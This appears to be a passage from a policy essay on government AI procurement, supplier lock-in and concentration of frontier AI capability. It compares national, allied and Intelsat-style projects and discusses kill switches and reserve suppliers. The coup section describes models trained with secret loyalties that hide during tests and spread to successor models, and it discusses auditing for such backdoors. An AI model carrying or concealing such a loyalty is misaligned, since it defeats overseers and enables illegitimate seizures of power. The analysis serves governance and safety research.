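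The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts when an agency renews them after that date. It still appears to be in force. The OECD added it to a catalogue of government AI policies in July 2026 (*OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)*, 2026). BSA, a software trade association, cited it as current policy in a filing the same month (*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment*, 2026).

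The memo's biggest gap is that it does not apply to intelligence agencies, AI for national security systems or most AI that agencies acquire for research. It would therefore not have required the Pentagon to prepare to move off Claude on classified networks, where moving was hardest. It also leaves agencies to negotiate the details, and a small agency may win few concessions from a large developer.

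### What each remedy costs

A second supplier is the most direct protection. In the earlier example, cutting the switching cost to 20 was worth 30 if a better rival appeared. If there is an even chance of that, the preparation is worth 15. Keeping a second model approved and in use for two years is therefore worthwhile at 6 a year, or 12 in total. At 10 a year, the total of 20 is too much for this purpose alone. If there is also a 10% chance of suddenly losing the first supplier, and the second would prevent 100 in disruption costs, the preparation is worth another 10. Its total value is then 25, which is more than the 20 spent.

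Staff need to use the second model for some real work, or they will not know how to use it in an emergency. But the agency may lose its volume discount if it splits the work between models. OMB suggests favouring suppliers that avoid bulk-pricing deals and minimum spending requirements. This makes it easier to leave a supplier but may raise the price per user.

Keeping data portable is a relatively cheap way to make a programme easier to leave. The agency pays for regular exports and for someone to check that another system can read them. It may also have to give up features that work only in one supplier's format, and staff who like those features will complain. I would still start with portable data, because an agency can keep its documents, corrections and test questions in an open format without asking a developer to give up anything valuable.

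Rights in adapted models cause much more conflict. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a contract clause that it had drafted under M-25-22, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) noted. Besides restricting refusals, the clause would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose during the contract, according to *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a letter from the advocacy group ARI. After companies objected, GSA published a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that this version limits the licence to the work in the contract, leaves the developer as owner of the underlying model, and does not require the developer to disclose the weights.

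BSA, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still objected that the government would own "custom developments", a term broad enough to cover fine-tuning that also improves a company's commercial product. It warned that companies might sell the government separate versions with fewer updates, or stop selling to it. BSA has an interest in protecting its members' property, and its filing does not show how many companies would leave. But the warning is most believable for the best developers, because they have the most other customers.

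Suppose that broad rights would give the agency the same flexibility as in the switching example, worth 15 over two years. If they drive away the best developer, and the next-best model is worth 10 less each year, the agency loses 20 over the same period, which is more than the flexibility is worth. Narrower rights would serve the agency better, such as ownership of its own training examples and a licence to keep running the adapted model for a year after the contract ends.

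A government could instead hold its own copy of the model's weights. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this frees it from depending on a supplier's policies or finances, because the supplier can't take the model away. The argument is strong for systems that must keep working during a dispute. However, the government then has to pay for the hardware and engineers itself, and its copy will gradually fall behind newer models. Grogan also claims that openly available models have caught up with the frontier. That would make this option much cheaper, but the claim is far from settled.

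Short contracts raise the yearly price because the developer has less time to recover its equipment costs. The developer that spread 40 of equipment costs over a four-year contract, at 10 a year, would need 20 a year over two years. It may also do less to tailor the system if it could lose the work so soon. A short contract makes leaving easier only if the agency can switch to a replacement before the contract expires. If approving and installing a replacement takes eight months, an agency that starts looking six months before the end of a one-year contract will have to renew it.

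## How funding choices concentrate capability

An agency can leave a developer only if another can take over its work. Governments influence how many such developers exist, usually without meaning to. They may end up with a monopoly after dropping the weakest team in a contest or buying one large computing cluster instead of four small ones.

### Counting suppliers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. Four equal suppliers give an index of 2,500 (4 × 25²), three equal suppliers give about 3,333, and a single supplier gives 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

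Elimination rounds push the index up by design. If every team in South Korea's national contest counts equally, the index started at 2,000 with five teams and rose to 3,333 when the ministry cut two. It fell to 2,500 when Motif joined and returned to 3,333 when Motif left. With two finalists it will be 5,000.

These figures measure how the ministry divided its support, not what Korean companies can do. Motif still has its model, which scored best of the four on benchmarks, but its share in the index is now zero.

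The Pentagon's four equal agreements of 2025 also scored 2,500 on the concentration index, but the military relied mainly on Claude on classified networks. If Claude did 90% of the AI work there and one other model did the rest, the index for that work was 8,200. That was the relevant figure when the Pentagon tried to stop using Claude.

After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon opened its classified networks to eight companies, TechSpot reported. Eight equal suppliers would score only 1,250 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, but the index does not account for these companies' dependence on one another. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run cloud systems that other companies' models need, so a dispute with one of them could cut off several suppliers at once. Nvidia supplies its own models and has backed Reflection AI, another of the eight, which had not yet released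 a model.

Contract shares also leave out what developers build with private money. To measure capability, a funder would have to find out who can train a frontier model, who controls enough processors to do it, and whose model is already approved and running where the government needs it.

### From a funding rule to a single developer

Pooling computing power concentrates capability because a large training run is hard to divide. If a ministry has 10,000 processors and a run needs 30,000 processor-months, one team using all the processors would finish in three months. Four teams with 2,500 processors each would each need a year, and the frontier would have advanced by then. A ministry that wants a frontier model therefore has a good reason to pool its processors, as South Korea plans to do, but only one team then learns how to train at that scale.

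A government can also concentrate computing power by having its orders filled first. Under American defence priority rules, companies must fill orders with a "DX" rating before any others. If a chipmaker produces 100,000 processors a month and a DX-rated project orders 80,000, everyone else has to share the remaining 20,000. Other developers may then be unable to buy the hardware to train a frontier model, even though nobody has banned them from training one.

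Secret data and sites also favour developers that already have clearance. They can test their models on real intelligence reports and learn what analysts need, while a newcomer has to guess, so its bid will probably be worse even if its model is better. Vetting is also slow. Anthropic's took 18 months, which is longer than many AI models stay competitive.

Winners gain experience, and experience helps them win again. Imagine two equally good developers that compete for three contracts in a row. If the contests were independent, there would be a 25% chance that one developer won all three. If each win raises the winner's chance in the next contest by 10 percentage points, the probability becomes

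2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.

The small-business awards made recipients more likely to win further awards but no more likely to sell to the military, which suggests that this advantage need not reflect a better product.

Some concentration would happen without any government money. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes frontier AI as having many features of a natural monopoly, since training is expensive and serving one more customer costs little. It estimates that frontier development costs multiply by 2.5 each year. But the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. If a frontier run costs 100 today and the price of computing stays the same, a frontier run in two years will cost about 625, while matching today's model will cost about 11.

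Fewer organisations may be able to lead, while more can follow a year or two behind. Davidson and colleagues counted four groups that trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty after that. They still expect the number of groups at the frontier to shrink, partly because of costs and because governments may merge projects.

### One project, an alliance or a market

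The best-known call for a national project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts. They also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI supply chain a DX rating.

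The recommendation is less specific than its name suggests, because it would fund "leading" AI, cloud and data centre companies and so could support several competing developers. Neither of its two actions includes a review gate, and multiyear contracts with a high cancellation ceiling would make the programme expensive to stop. President Trump also compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission spreads its money widely.

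In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies. It would start with one pilot cluster and one training run. If the pilot went well, the partners would pay for a larger cluster and decide every one or two years whether to continue. The partnership would eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects by getting the newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively. Allies would contribute money, chips and researchers, but the US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting them.

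Staged funding is the plan's best feature, but its reviews would become less useful over time. While private projects still exist, the partners can compare results and send the next round of money elsewhere. Once the partnership has absorbed its rivals, reviewers would have no other project to compare it with, and a government that ended it would have no alternative to fund. Belfield acknowledged that the plan would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the four projects had equal shares, that would raise the index from 2,500 to 10,000.

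A third design copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States founded it in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Members invested money, shared the returns and had access to the technology, while private companies competed to build the satellites. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969.

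The United States started with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, but some important decisions needed another 12.5%. If members had not agreed on matters such as budgets and launches after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could overrule Europe with their help but could not act alone. In return for favourable initial terms, it promised to renegotiate, and the final agreement capped its share at 40%.

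Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. The project would have nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. They would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. It would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The author presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong.

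| Design | Who decides | Frontier projects | How it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| National programme (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission) | US government | One programme, possibly with several developers | President or Congress ends it |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | US government, after consulting allies | Several at first, then perhaps one | Partners decline to fund the next cluster |
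| Intelsat-type venture (Forethought) | Member countries, with votes based on investment | One | Members vote, or a founder uses a kill switch |
| Several suppliers | Each developer and its customers | Several | Customers drop one; stopping all of them takes a law or an agreement |

Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project came first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he noted that the field has no consensus. The low rank for feasibility matters more than an equal weighting of the criteria would suggest, because the project can only provide its other benefits if it goes ahead.

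### Would one project be more secure?

A single project has fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this premise up to a point. If three separate projects each have a 10% chance of losing their weights to a thief, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

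A single project would have to be almost three times as easy to steal from as each of several separate projects before it became the worse choice. The same arithmetic applies to accidents, because each extra project is another chance for someone to build a dangerous model by mistake.

But a single project would attract more determined thieves, who might strike before its defences were ready. It might employ so many people in so many buildings that it would have more weak points than the three smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks stronger security would help more against criminals than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

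Governments can also protect several projects at once. If government help cut the risk of theft at each of three projects to 3%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 9%. The security argument for a single project is therefore strongest if the government can protect only one properly. Even then, a successful thief may get a more powerful model than any of the three smaller projects would have had.

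### Would it reduce racing?

Developers that compete to release the next model have a reason to skimp on testing. Merging them into one project removes much of that pressure, though some would remain between teams. Competition also helps safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. A regulator could keep those benefits and require every developer to do the same tests.

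The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooling processors gave the United States a longer lead, it could slow down later and still stay ahead. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might delay a large American project. For example, if pooling added four months to an eight-month lead, but Chinese centralisation cut it by three and bureaucracy by another two, the lead would shrink to seven months.

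Belfield thinks an alliance would alarm China less than a purely American project because it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack in secret. That seems reasonable, but the argument does not apply to a national project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. A government that had told voters it was in a race would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

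### Is one project easier to stop?

A government that controls the only frontier project can halt frontier work with one order. With three developers, it needs three agreements or a law, and any developer that refuses can argue that the others will take its customers. For a funder, this is probably the best argument for a single project, because halting one developer does not stop the work if it moves to another.

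However, someone first has to notice the danger and be willing to act. When there is only one project, most people who understand the technology work for it. The government is supposed to judge the project's models, but it may also rely on them for intelligence and military work. The Pentagon kept using Claude in a war after announcing that it was a supply chain risk. A government with no alternative supplier would have an even stronger reason to keep using a model it doubted.

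Invented probabilities can illustrate how these effects compare. Suppose that with one project, there is a 50% chance that someone in authority learns of a danger and a 60% chance that they then stop the work. With three projects, rival experts raise the chance of discovery to 90%, and each developer has an independent 70% chance of stopping.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that the dangerous work stops |
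|---|---|---|
| One project | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |
| Three projects, all dangerous | 0.9 × 0.7³ | 31% |
| Three projects, one dangerous | 0.9 × 0.7 | 63% |
| One project with good outside evaluators | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% |

The first two results are almost the same, so slightly different assumptions could favour either design. The number of projects matters much more when the danger comes from a fault in one developer's model, because only that developer has to stop and its customers can switch to the others. If the danger comes from the level of capability itself, all three developers have to stop, and being able to stop the work in one place becomes much more useful.

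The last row suggests that a government that chooses one project should spend heavily on outside evaluators. They add 24 percentage points here because the single project starts with so few informed critics.

### The risk of a coup

A more serious objection to a single project is that the people who control it might use it to seize power. Coups normally need many helpers, such as soldiers to obey unlawful orders and officials to keep the state running afterwards. Davidson and colleagues argued that very advanced AI could do this work instead, and that ordinary people would then lose the chance to refuse.

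The 2025 paper "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside an AI project could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which it would hide during tests and pass on to later models it helped build. A few people could also keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had much weaker ones.

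Having only one project makes each of these problems worse. Outside auditors would know far less than the project about how to hide or detect a loyalty in a model, and the models they used for the audit might come from the same project. With several developers, the military could use one company's model to monitor another's. Without competitors, the project would also have less commercial reason to share its best model with the public.

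The argument depends on AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. Davidson and colleagues considered the systems of April 2025 far below that level, and they made no claim about how many leaders would want to stage a coup. Researchers have built models that hide a different goal until a trigger appears, which makes secret loyalties plausible. But nobody has shown that such a loyalty could survive a long chain of models and a serious military inspection.

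Competition would not remove the risk either. Any of several companies' chief executives might be tempted to attempt a coup, and a private company may face less scrutiny from a legislature than a public project would. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so control of a quarter of a country's military robots might be enough. Davidson and colleagues therefore wanted the military to buy from multiple providers that also use AI from different projects. Four drone makers with equal market shares would score 2,500 on the index, but if they all ran the same model, they would share any hidden loyalty it had.

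A lead of a few months could also become decisive. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI completely takes over AI research. If that is even roughly right, a country could have four funded developers and see one pull so far ahead that the other three no longer mattered.

Forethought concluded that merging Western AI projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stressed how uncertain this was. A later Forethought plan tentatively prefers an international project to any other feasible arrangement. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the later plan tries to divide control of the project among countries. Much depends on whether those countries would still share control once the project had produced something extremely valuable.

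### Votes, keys and kill switches

The 2026 plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, the other founders 15%, and countries that agree not to train frontier models 10%. Later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Decisions about releasing weights, deploying a model or choosing its basic goals need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

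The share figures leave a gap that a treaty would have to close. Companies may buy some of the 23%, but only countries can vote. If companies bought all of it and the rules counted only the shares that countries held, the American share of the vote would be

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%,

which is just over two-thirds. The United States would then meet the first condition by itself, and only the need for five other founders would restrain it.

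The plan's list of major decisions also omits starting or continuing a training run. If these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could continue a run that every other member wanted to stop. A funder more worried about danger than delay could require a two-thirds vote to start each large run, so that the work would stop unless most partners approved it.

Two technical measures would back up the votes. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to cooperate to unlock them. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. A single country would then find it difficult to seize the model but could stop it fairly easily, which is sensible for a dangerous technology.

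If any of the nine founders could use a shutdown switch alone, the project would be easy to disrupt. If each had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake or to win an unrelated argument, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be about 17% a year. Requiring two founders to act together would greatly reduce this risk. But the switches would have to work even if the host government sent soldiers into the building, and it is hard to be confident that they would. Intelsat offers little guidance here because its members argued about who should control satellites, not about whether to turn them off.

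### Evaluators and access rules

Independent evaluators need money that the project cannot withdraw. They also need access to the model, its training data and its training code, since a hidden loyalty may be easier to find in the data than in the model's answers. One per cent of South Korea's planned frontier budget would be 47 billion won, or about $35 million. That could support a serious testing team, though a small one compared with the developer's staff.

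Qualified evaluators may be harder to find. If only one project trains frontier models, evaluators who have never worked there will gradually fall behind. The funder could pay for staff to move between the project and the testing team, but evaluators who hope to return to the project may be reluctant to criticise it. A smaller second developer would be a better source of experts with nothing to gain from a favourable result.

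Published rules on who can use a project's AI models would limit how much capability its leaders can keep for themselves. Davidson and colleagues suggested that these rules should depend on what a model can do. They proposed that people who defend important computer systems should get hacking tools before anyone else, and that models that are good at political strategy should usually be widely available, so that no party has them to itself. They also proposed that several government bodies should oversee military research, and that auditors as well as employees should have access to models that can do AI research.

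A single project could also let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Belfield compared this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends it to licensed power stations. This arrangement would restore some competition in services, but everyone would still depend on the same original model. A government could also withdraw the licences later, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling or lose its customers. Long contracts would make withdrawal harder, because the licensed companies could sue.

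Davidson and colleagues also thought contracts could let both the government and the developer veto particularly dangerous uses, and considered this among the more practical safeguards. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic casts doubt on that, because a veto offers much less protection if the government can punish a developer for using it.

### What a reserve supplier costs

The US military has often funded two suppliers of the same equipment, and its fighter engines are a useful test of whether this is worthwhile. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney alone made the engines for the F-15 and F-16, and its engine had problems with stalls and worn parts. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative. In 1984 it split the next year's order, buying 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney.

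The Air Force later estimated that the competition saved about 21% over the engines' lifetimes. It based this on its own estimate of what a single supplier would have charged, so the true saving may be smaller. The split order still scored 6,250 on the Herfindahl index, far above the level at which competition authorities start to worry. Two suppliers may be enough to change a company's behaviour if the customer can move its next order to the other supplier.

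The F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield used as a model for his partnership, made the opposite choice. It first planned two competing engines. In 2007 Congress's audit office estimated that keeping the second would cost another $3.6–4.5 billion, which the Pentagon would recover if competition cut costs by 10.3–12.3%. Based on past experience, the auditors thought it was reasonable to expect savings of that size. Pentagon leaders disagreed and cancelled the second engine in 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion on it. In 2014 an engine fire led to the grounding of the whole fleet.

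These figures do not apply directly to AI. The Pentagon buys thousands of engines, so a lower price on each can repay the cost of developing a second design. A government that funds a national model pays to train it once, and funding a second developer of the same size would nearly double the cost. If a government only wants access to finished models, adding a second supplier costs much less because private customers have already paid for most of the development.

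A smaller reserve team may be the best compromise for a national model. Suppose the main project costs 100 and a second team that trains models a tenth of the size costs 10. If the main project fails or has to stop, the second team can take over and save the government 60. The reserve team pays for itself if the chance of that happening is above one in six. It is worth more if its engineers can also test the main project's model.

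The second team needs a realistic chance of winning the larger job, or its best people will leave. The Air Force could offer both engine makers a share of each year's order, but a ministry with only one cluster might have to offer the second team a turn using it. The agreement should also specify what happens to the second team after a safety stop. If the government halts the main project because its model is dangerous and then gives the cluster to the second team, that team could end up building the same model.
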